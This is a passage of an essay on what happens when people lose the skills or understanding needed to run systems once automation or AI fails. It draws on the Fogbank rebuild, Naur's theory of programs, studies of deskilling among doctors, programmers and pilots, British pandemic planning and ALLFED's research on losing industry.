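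The history of copied bombs is less convincing. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* notes that copying it still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. But the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect knowledge of the design. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, which gave it some of the tacit knowledge as well as the physics. Either those scientists knew only parts of the work, or much of the delay had nothing to do with knowledge.

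Interviews with American weapons designers give more direct evidence. The designers used programs of up to a million lines to predict explosions, and considered a prediction good if the measured result was within 25% of it. They admitted that a program sometimes gave the right answer and they didn't know why. They had an interest in presenting their judgment as irreplaceable, but this admission is unflattering, which makes their account more credible.

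### Naur's argument about programs

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought software had the same weakness. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that a programmer's main product is a "theory" of the program, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He used "theory" to mean the understanding that lets someone explain how each part of a program relates to the world, justify how it is written, and see how best to change it.

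His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it, and they had the full code, its documentation and advice from the group that wrote it. In several major cases they proposed additions that ignored features discussed at length in the documentation and would have ruined the compiler's structure. The first group spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but many patches had made it ineffective.

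Naur called a program dead once the team that understood it had broken up. A dead program can keep producing useful results for years, and the loss shows only when somebody needs to change it. He considered it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the program and solve the problem afresh.

Two anecdotes from one author cannot prove anything impossible, and Fogbank suggests that Naur was too pessimistic. The new team started with incomplete records and came to understand the material better than its original makers had. However, they learned about the impurity from their own investigation, which took years.

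### The search for COBOL programmers in 2020

When the pandemic closed businesses in the spring of 2020, millions of Americans claimed unemployment benefits within weeks. Several states processed the claims with programs written decades earlier in COBOL, a language from 1959 that few younger programmers had learned. In April, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, asked for volunteers who knew it. Kansas and Connecticut were also struggling with old systems, and many of the people who could help had retired.

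On Naur's view, a retired bank programmer who knew COBOL could read New Jersey's code but would not know why the state had written it that way, so former staff of the benefits office would be far more useful. The states also needed to change their software, because Congress had added $600 a week to benefits and extended them to self-employed people.

People may have blamed the old code too much, though. The historian Mar Hicks argued that New Jersey's COBOL programs had kept working and that the problem was the newer website where people filed their claims. If so, the state was looking for experts in the part that hadn't failed, and others who don't understand a system they depend on might make the same mistake.

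### Programs that no person has understood

The benefits programs at least had authors who once understood them. When an AI agent writes a program, the engineer who approves it may have read only a summary and the test results. That engineer usually knows what the program is for but may be unable to explain why it is structured the way it is. Researchers have begun to measure how well programmers understand code they produced with AI.

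The AI could be said to have the theory of a program it wrote. Naur thought only people could have such a theory, but his tests for it are practical, and AI models can explain a program, give reasons for its design and change it. By those tests, an AI-written program is alive as long as a capable model is available. If an outage or a government order removes the model, the effect is the same as a whole programming team leaving on one day. The program keeps running, and people notice the loss when it needs a repair.

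The AI's explanations may also be wrong. A model that starts a new session without notes from the earlier work has to infer the reasons for a design from the code, as a newly hired programmer would, and it may give a plausible reason that was not the real one. Companies can reduce this problem by having the agent record its reasons and rejected alternatives as it works, which would leave better records than Fogbank's makers did.

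### What AI can recover from old records

AI also makes old systems much easier to understand. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory can now search more than two million weapons documents with an AI tool called Terrier, according to the lab's *The knowledge issue* (2026). Terrier's manager said that cataloguing eight decades of documents by hand would have taken a person about 2,000 years. Researchers ask questions in ordinary language, and Terrier returns results from the relevant documents, which should make it easier to check an answer against the original.

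Such a tool might well have shortened the search for Fogbank's missing ingredient. It could have found the original scientists' reports of similar failures and listed every difference between the old raw material and the new. But it could not have found an explanation that nobody had written down. The same issue of the magazine stresses mentoring as a way to pass on lessons that manuals and databases don't contain. Los Alamos also records interviews with experienced staff, which *You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023) describes as a way to capture knowledge that might otherwise be lost.

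AI can both read about programs and rewrite them. In the 2026 repeat of the missile-interceptor experiment, many of the programs that AI agents wrote from the old specification made no errors. It is now often cheap to follow Naur's advice to discard a dead program and start again, which used to be expensive. But the interceptor experiment had an unusually complete specification, whereas an old benefits system may contain rules that exist only in its code. Some of those rules will be mistakes that other programs now rely on.

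All this help disappears if the AI itself fails. A company can prepare by having the AI write explanations in advance and keeping them on paper or on a separate computer. It can also keep a second model on its own machines. But an explanation that no engineer has used to fix anything may have gaps that nobody notices until the outage.

### How much understanding each task needs

How much the loss of AI matters depends on whether people then have to restart, repair or rebuild a system. Restarting means getting intact equipment or software running again. Repairing means finding and fixing a fault, and rebuilding means making the system, or an essential part of it, again.

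| Task | What people need to understand | Example | Time usually available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | The order of the steps, which conditions are safe and what normal operation looks like | Ukrainian crews closing breakers | Hours |
| Repair | How the parts affect one another, well enough to predict what a change will do | AWS engineers correcting DynamoDB's address records | Hours or days |
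| Rebuild | What the system must do, and which features of the old one are essential | Fogbank | Months or years |

Staff who could not have designed a system can still restart it with a good written procedure and some practice. But once a step fails, they have to make repairs, as happened in Portugal when both black-start stations failed to start at first.

Repair needs less understanding if staff can swap the faulty part for a good one. The Polish heating plant did this when it reloaded saved copies of its control programs. Without a good copy, someone has to work out what is wrong. Naur described programmers who diagnosed faults in a 200,000-line factory-monitoring system. They had worked on it for years and relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew.

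Rebuilding requires the most understanding, but it also allows the most time, and the AI will probably be back before the work is finished. The outages of September 2026, for example, lasted less than four hours. The greatest danger is therefore a difficult repair during an AI outage, when people need a deep understanding of the system immediately. A company that can't keep all its old skills should first keep the ability to diagnose faults in services that people can't go a day without.

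A replacement doesn't have to copy the original system. The substitute for Fogbank cost $23 million to develop, about as much as fixing Fogbank itself. Its designers didn't need to fully understand the original, but they had to show that the substitute would work, which was difficult without nuclear tests. Software is easier to check because engineers can give the old and new programs the same inputs and compare the results. They can do this only while the old program still runs, so a company that wants a simpler replacement for an AI-run system should build and test it before the AI fails.

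## Doctors, programmers and pilots once the automation is gone

Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave the operator with the rest. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can make the operator's problems worse. The operator still has to watch the automation, which people do badly when hardly anything happens, and take over when it fails, which usually means handling an unusual fault at short notice. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, but operators had kept up their skill by doing that routine work, which the automation now does.

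Bainbridge thought operators may matter more as control systems become more advanced. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and that later generations won't have those skills. Researchers have since tested doctors, programmers and pilots without their usual tools, and the results support part of this argument.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

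In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools help by marking suspicious growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Once introduced, the tool was on some days and off on others, and the study used only the AI-free days. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool was introduced and in 145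 of 648 (22.4%) when working without it afterwards. The confidence interval for this six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

If the AI caused the whole drop, it cut the detection rate of doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience by a fifth within about three months. That seems too fast for them to have forgotten their skills. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them. If the problem is attention, doctors can probably recover more quickly than if they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma.

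However, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come. The study also had no comparison group of clinics that never received the AI.

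The results with AI suggest that something else also changed. The same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI, still below the original 28.4%. In randomised trials, AI raised the rate by about eight points on average, so it should have lifted even the reduced rate of 22.4% to about 30%. Either this AI helped much less than usual, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

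### Studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

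| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI-free days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the AI was removed than at the start. This is reassuring, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a drop from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The AI had also made no clear difference to these doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

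Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the harm may disappear once doctors have worked without AI for a while.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Doctors' detection rates in the rooms without AI did not decline, but doctors normally improve over three years, which could hide some harm from the AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team agreed that its findings call for caution.

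*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among doctors in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues called their own study "hypothesis-generating" in reply to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

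### Programmers who learned with AI

A randomised experiment on programmers gives stronger evidence about cause. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

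The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 ÷ 27 is 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the task, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing them.

The AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. But it did help people finish. Everyone in the AI group completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

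The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
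| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. So the experiment shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but not that a company could prevent this by telling staff to ask more questions.

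More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. AI users scored lower on average at every level of experience, so experienced engineers may also fail to learn a new system if AI does the work for them. But the experiment lasted about an hour, and the gap might narrow over months in a real job. It could also widen with today's AI agents, which leave people less to do than the chat assistant in the experiment.

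### Pilots without their flight computers

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly with a computer that follows a programmed route and tracks the aircraft's position. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and secretly introduced instrument failures. A copilot carried out the pilots' orders but did not point out problems.

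| Task without the usual automation | Serious errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course by hand while approaching the airport area | 1 of 48 |
| Holding the assigned altitude by hand on the same stretch | 5 of 48 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Holding the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
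| Avoiding a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

The pilots controlled the aircraft well by hand, although only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automation off. They did much worse at navigation. Nearly all could still operate the old radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what they had to do next, and only one completed the navigation test without an error.

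The pilots were good at noticing instrument failures but much worse at dealing with them. Everyone remarked on the faulty altimeter, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the experiment can't show how much they had forgotten. False airspeed readings might confuse any pilot. But Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that did test pilots before and after a break from flying. After four months, the pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures, following the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

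Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This suggests that pilots can preserve their skills by following what the automation does, though it's also possible that less capable pilots are more easily distracted.

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, causing false readings, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people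 on board died. French investigators found that the two copilots had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in handling unreliable airspeed readings. They had probably never learned these skills, so the crash is a poor example of pilots forgetting them.

### Which skills fade, and whether practice restores them

Physical routines seem to last longest if people once learned them well. The ability to follow a changing situation and diagnose faults is easier to lose. Crews at an electricity company might remember how to close a circuit breaker for years after they can no longer judge whether closing it is safe.

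The 1971 experiment suggests that mental skills can fade within four months. American aviation rules are also stricter about these skills. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but can go only six months without flying by instruments, which is mentally harder. None of the studies measured what happens when people rely on AI for ten years and then suddenly lose it. Casner's study of pilots comes closest, but airlines retrain their pilots regularly, and many other employers don't retrain their staff this way.

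There is little evidence on whether practice restores a faded skill, because none of the three main studies retrained people and tested them again. The Norwegian trial is consistent with a quick recovery, but it would have missed a short-lived problem. If a doctor's detection rate dropped from 28% to 22% for the first 20 examinations without AI and then recovered, the average over 100 examinations would be 26.8%, which a trial of that size could not distinguish from 28%. Even a brief drop could matter to a company whose AI has just failed, because the emergency may be over before its staff regain their skill.

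The kind of practice probably matters too. Seven of Casner's pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn to handle those but not to investigate unfamiliar ones. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work with the AI switched off, but nobody has shown how much people need. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American in 2026 that there is no established solution to deskilling.

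### Skills that people never learn

People can usually relearn a lost skill faster than a beginner can learn it. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this for memory in the 1880s, when he relearned lists of syllables in less time than they had first taken him, even when he could no longer recite them. A grid operator who has not restarted a power station for ten years may need a few days of practice, while one who has never run the grid without AI may need years and a teacher. Written instructions won't replace the teacher if part of the skill is tacit.

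A missing skill is also harder to notice if people never learned it. A clinic can compare a doctor's detection rate with their rate before AI arrived, but a doctor who trained with AI from the start has no earlier rate. The clinic would have to test that doctor without AI to find out whether the skill is missing.

As staff retire, fewer operators will have ever done the job without AI. If a company replaces 5% of its operators each year, starting with the oldest, then ten years after AI takes over, half of them will never have worked without it. After twenty years, none of the original operators will be left. Early tests may therefore overstate how well later staff would cope without AI, because the people tested learned the job before it arrived.

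Shen and Tamkin's experiment is the best evidence here that AI can prevent learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of learners practise differently from older ones in a way that fits heavy AI use, but its tests don't establish that AI caused the change. AI may also help beginners. The Japanese team's reply cites a retrospective study which found that using AI early in training improved trainees' later colonoscopies. An AI may teach beginners by pointing out what they have missed, but it leaves them little to learn from if it writes the whole program.

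### Whether every skill is worth keeping

Some lost skills don't matter. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because they can deal with many of those complications without open surgery (Tanner, 2026, in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue that doctors who spend less effort spotting polyps during a colonoscopy can spend more on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about the polyps they find.

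A calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by eight points when it is on, the average in trials, and regular use lowers it by six points when it is off, as in Poland. If the AI is unavailable for a share x of examinations, patients gain overall as long as

8 × (1 − x) > 6 × x

This is true until x reaches about 57%, so even a very unreliable AI would be worth using. The Polish clinics saw no such gain, but Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that AI raised detection among doctors of all skill levels in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals.

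The calculation works for colonoscopy because an adenoma missed on a day without AI does no more harm than one missed on any other day. Clinics can also postpone many examinations until the AI is back. On a power grid, however, an hour without competent operators could black out a whole region, and good results in all the other hours would not make up for it.

A skill is safe to lose if people can wait for the tool to return, or if they have another tool that won't fail at the same time. Chehade's younger surgeons can treat many complications with other keyhole techniques, though surgeons still open the abdomen for some severe injuries. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation was available, then resumed the lessons in 2015 because an enemy might disrupt the satellites.

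People also need to keep any skill they use to check the AI. A programmer who can't find faults in code can't tell whether an AI's repair is sound, even while the AI is working normally. Remembering a library's exact commands matters much less, because programmers can look them up in a manual. Airline pilots could probably forget how to tune an old radio receiver without much harm, as long as they could still work out where they were and which of their instruments was wrong.

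## British pandemic planning and preparing for the wrong disaster

Casner's airline pilots had rehearsed a few instrument failures, which did not help them with unfamiliar ones. The British government prepared for pandemics in a similar way. In 2019 an international index ranked the UK second for health security. When Covid-19 arrived months later, officials almost immediately abandoned their only pandemic strategy. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

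### Why officials planned for influenza

Civil servants assessed each type of emergency using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a single version that was bad but plausible. In 2019 they had two scenarios for new infectious diseases, an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and an outbreak of another disease that would kill 200. The UK death toll from Covid-19, more than 200,000, fell between the two.

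Officials had based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003 but caused only one confirmed infection in Britain. Their scientific advisers thought another such outbreak was likely but warned that nobody could estimate its size.

Concentrating on flu made sense on the official figures. The health department put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year and the worst-case death toll at 750,000. If every flu pandemic were that bad, flu would kill an average of 22,500 people a year. Even if another disease killed 200 people every year, flu would still account for 99% of the expected deaths. The error was to leave out a large outbreak of any other disease, which in effect gave it a probability of zero.

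Officials also believed that the flu strategy, written in 2011, would work for other diseases, and described it as "ready for flu, ready for anything". But the planners had assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so they prepared mainly to cope with the sick and the dead, including up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Britain therefore had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people on a large scale. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that planning to cope with a virus rather than stop it was a bigger error than planning for flu. He had a reason to blame a strategy he had inherited, but he was probably right, since a serious plan to stop flu would have included much of what Covid-19 required.

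Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning team, replied that nobody could plan for everything and that her team lacked the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepted that surprises happen but not that Covid-19 was one, because SARS and the related disease MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. South Korea expanded its laboratories and isolation facilities after a MERS outbreak in 2015 and used them against Covid-19 in January 2020. But South Korea had also prepared for the last disease to hit it, and was fortunate that the next one was similar.

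### Exercises and unfinished work

Britain rehearsed for a coronavirus in February 2016, when Exercise Alice simulated a MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases. The exercise produced a list of 12 actions, including writing a paper on South Korea's response and comparing compulsory quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the paper or the comparison. Local councils would have had to help with any quarantine, but their national association did not hear of the exercise until 2022.

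Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016, with more than 950 participants over three days. It began in the seventh week of an imaginary flu pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the virus early. Facebook's engineers had similarly never practised losing their whole backbone. The organisers concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic, but by June 2020, 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons were still incomplete. Social care was one of the weaknesses the organisers had identified. Ford (2026) reports in *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry* that the inquiry later found poor planning by local government had contributed to the pandemic's devastating effect on social care.

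One reason for the delay was Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. Staff moved to it from pandemic planning, and the board responsible for acting on Cygnus did not meet for a year from November 2018. Hallett found, however, that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. The no-deal preparation also had benefits. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, testified that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy against Covid-19, and officials had learned more about supplies of medicines.

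The deeper problem was that the same small team prepared for many kinds of emergency and also responded to them, so each new crisis delayed preparations for all the others. One official counted at least 32 events since 2009 that had forced the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, to reorder its work.

### What the government has changed

The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the flu strategy in March 2026. Officials are now planning for five routes by which diseases spread, including the air, insect bites and contaminated food or water. This approach is better because a plan for airborne diseases covers both flu and coronaviruses. The government also intends to expand testing and contact tracing, stockpile laboratory chemicals and draft a law with options for different diseases, according to National Health Executive.

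In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, which ministers called the largest pandemic simulation in British history. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, the three main days covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a disease. Unlike Cygnus, it therefore let people practise an early response. It simulated only one disease, but the government argued in the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) that the lessons would apply to others.

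Pegasus showed that people needed to know more clearly who makes which decisions, particularly in local areas. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that local emergency planners had already complained of inconsistent guidance and too few resources after a smaller rehearsal. The government promised a full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the three main days. Hallett had recommended publishing within three months of an exercise ending, but part of the delay is due to a final phase on recovery, planned for summer 2026.

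Hallett also wanted the Cabinet Office to lead preparations for emergencies that affect the whole country, because one department cannot direct the others. The UK government (2026) kept the health department in the lead for pandemics, with support from the Cabinet Office. *Are we ready?* (2026), published in November by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, says the government "appears complacent". It criticises most plans for still dealing with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, and not with several that happen together or cause one another.

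### Preparing for a disaster nobody can name

Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that officials could not keep a specific response ready for every possibility but could build "generic capabilities". In capability-based planning, planners consider many emergencies, list the tasks each would require, and build the abilities that appear on most of the lists. A laboratory network that can test a million people a week would be useful against many diseases. Similarly, staff who can run a service without its AI would be useful whether they lost the AI through an outage, a government order or a faulty update.

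Capabilities are easy to claim, though. The 2011 strategy also described itself as flexible. A capability needs a number and a deadline, such as a million tests a week within a month, and someone has to check that people can meet them.

Specific measures can still be the better choice. Suppose a government can afford either a measure that averts 90% of the loss from one named disaster or a general reserve that averts 40% of the loss from any disaster. Let s be the named disaster's share of the total expected loss, which counts both how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do. The specific measure averts 0.9s of the total and the reserve averts 0.4, so the reserve is better when

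s < 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%

British officials had in effect put flu's share at 99%, so by this rule they should have spent everything on flu. The rule works only as well as s is estimated, and s is hardest to estimate when some of the disasters are unknown.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision-making for what they call deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are or how the system works. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, then revise it and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

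One way to compare plans is by regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved. The table shows regret in the reserve example when nobody knows whether s is 20% or 80%. It assumes that half the money buys half the protection and that the two kinds of protection can be added together.

| Spending | Loss averted if s is 20% | Loss averted if s is 80% | Largest regret |
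|---|---|---|---|
| All on the specific measure | 18% | 72% | 22 points |
| All on the reserve | 40% | 40% | 32 points |
| Half on each | 29% | 56% | 16 points |

Splitting the money is never the best choice here, but it is never very far from it. Robust decision-making might well have exposed the flaw in the British plan, since analysts who varied the size of the non-flu outbreak would soon have reached one that the plan could not handle. But it would have missed the flaw if they had simulated only varieties of flu, however many they tried.

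Woods, the researcher who blamed pressure for the outages of November 2026, uses "graceful extensibility" to mean a system's capacity to stretch when events go beyond what its designers planned for. A brittle system, by contrast, works well up to its limit and then collapses. Any team can run out of capacity, so Woods asks whether its members notice in time, whether they can change how they work, and whether neighbouring teams will lend them people or equipment. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's remote assistants reached their limit before enough help arrived.

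A system needs some slack to stretch. The National Health Service had little because its hospitals were already full every winter. Woods's theory does not specify how many spare beds a health minister should buy, but the minister can measure related things, such as how long a hospital would take to double its intensive care staff. Spare capacity is also hard to keep because it looks like waste in every year without a disaster.

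### Keeping preparations going in quiet years

In 2006 California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, was worried about bird flu, and the state spent more than $200 million on emergency medical supplies, including three 200-bed mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and 50 million respirator masks. Crews could set up a hospital within 72 hours. In 2011, during a budget crisis, the state stopped paying to store and maintain the hospitals and supplies. Reporters from the Los Angeles Times and Reveal found in 2020, when the state was searching for beds, masks and ventilators, that the cut had saved at most $5.8 million a year.

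Keeping the programme going for those nine years would have cost about $52 million, a quarter of the original price. The hospitals might not have mattered much, since many field hospitals that American authorities opened in spring 2020 treated few or no patients. The masks and ventilators would probably have been more useful, although the state would have had to replace the masks as they expired.

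The politicians who make such cuts seldom face the consequences. If a disaster has a 3% chance of happening each year, a government that cuts the reserve for a five-year term has an 86% chance (0.97^5) of reaching the next election without one. It can spend the savings immediately, while its successors bear most of the risk.

Finland makes it harder to cut spending on emergency preparations. Its National Emergency Supply Agency holds stocks of fuel, grain, medical supplies and other essentials, and works with companies to keep vital services going. A fee on energy use pays for this through a fund outside the ordinary state budget, so funding continues unless politicians change the arrangement. The agency can also sell fuel and grain before they spoil and replace them. In March 2020 it released masks from its stores while other countries were competing to buy them.

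Steady funding did not prevent mistakes. In April 2020 the agency's chief executive lost the job after the agency agreed to spend about €10 million on masks that proved unsuitable for hospitals. The fund may not be the main reason for Finland's success either. The country has a long border with Russia and a history of wartime shortages, so its voters may support stockpiles that Californians would not. A country that copied the fee without that support might soon abolish it.

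Britain's arrangement is closer to California's. The new pandemic strategy comes with about £1 billion for health protection, but only for the current spending period, and later governments will decide what follows. Using a capability in ordinary years is an inexpensive way to keep it. Laboratories, for example, can test for winter flu on the machines they would need in a pandemic. Another inexpensive way is to prepare research studies that scientists can start as soon as an outbreak begins. The health department committed only about £3.8 million to nine such studies between 2009 and January 2020.

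### If electricity or industry failed worldwide

Spain restarted its grid with power from France and Morocco, and Ukraine's distributors could draw on a live national grid. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research charity, studies what people could do if electricity or industry failed across much of the world and no outside help was available. Possible causes include an extreme solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a huge cyberattack, or a pandemic so severe that workers stayed at home.

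In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Mörsdorf and colleagues, several of them from ALLFED, estimated how losing industrial supplies would affect farming. They used current harvests around the world to build a statistical model of how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and irrigation, then reduced or removed the industrial supplies. In the model, yields of maize, rice, soya beans and wheat fell by 15–37% in the first year, while farmers still had some stocks, and by 35–48% once those had run out. Yields fell by up to 75% in parts of Europe and the Americas, but by much less in most African countries, where farmers use fewer industrial supplies.

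These figures are plausible as a rough guide. When Sri Lanka suddenly banned imports of synthetic fertiliser in 2021, its next main rice harvest shrank by more than a third, even though farmers still had fuel and electricity. But the model compares farms that use few industrial supplies today with farms that use many, and these differ in other ways too. Farmers who have always worked without tractors own animals and hand tools and know how to use them. A farmer who lost a tractor overnight would have none of these advantages, so the first harvests could be worse than the model predicts. The model also leaves out whether food could reach the cities. Hunger might depend more on transport than on yields, since people could eat much of the grain that now feeds livestock if it reached them.

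ALLFED's researchers have proposed ways to cope, such as using animals for farm work and transport, and running vehicles on gas made from wood, as many Europeans did in the Second World War. Each method works on its own, but nobody has tested whether a modern country could adopt them within months without reliable communications.

The probability of such a disaster is far less certain than its effect on crops. A 2008 workshop report from the US National Research Council suggested that recovery from an extreme solar storm could take four to ten years, because the storm might destroy large transformers that are slow to replace. In 2012 the organisation that oversees North American grid reliability concluded that the most likely result of a severe storm was a voltage collapse without mass destruction of transformers. If operators still knew how to restart the grid, they could then do so, probably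 within hours or days.

This uncertainty makes it hard to say how much money the problem deserves. In 2021, David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, and colleagues compared preparing for a loss of electricity and industry with research on the safety of advanced AI, judging both by their benefit to the long-term future. Their study, a companion to *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods*, estimated how likely it was that the 30-millionth dollar spent on such preparations would do more good than a dollar spent on AI safety.

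The answer was about 88% with inputs partly from a poll at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and about 50% with inputs from one of the authors. The result therefore depends heavily on personal judgement, and ALLFED would benefit from the spending.

The crop model is more useful for deciding what to prepare than for deciding how much to spend. It identifies the supplies that farmers would miss most. A government could cheaply check part of the model by paying a few farms to go a season without synthetic fertiliser, pesticides or diesel.

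## Proposals for keeping people able to run AI-dependent infrastructure

In a SANS Institute survey of industrial companies, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that engineers were less confident than security chiefs that their plants would survive an attack. The engineers' doubts deserve more weight because engineers would have to keep the plants running.

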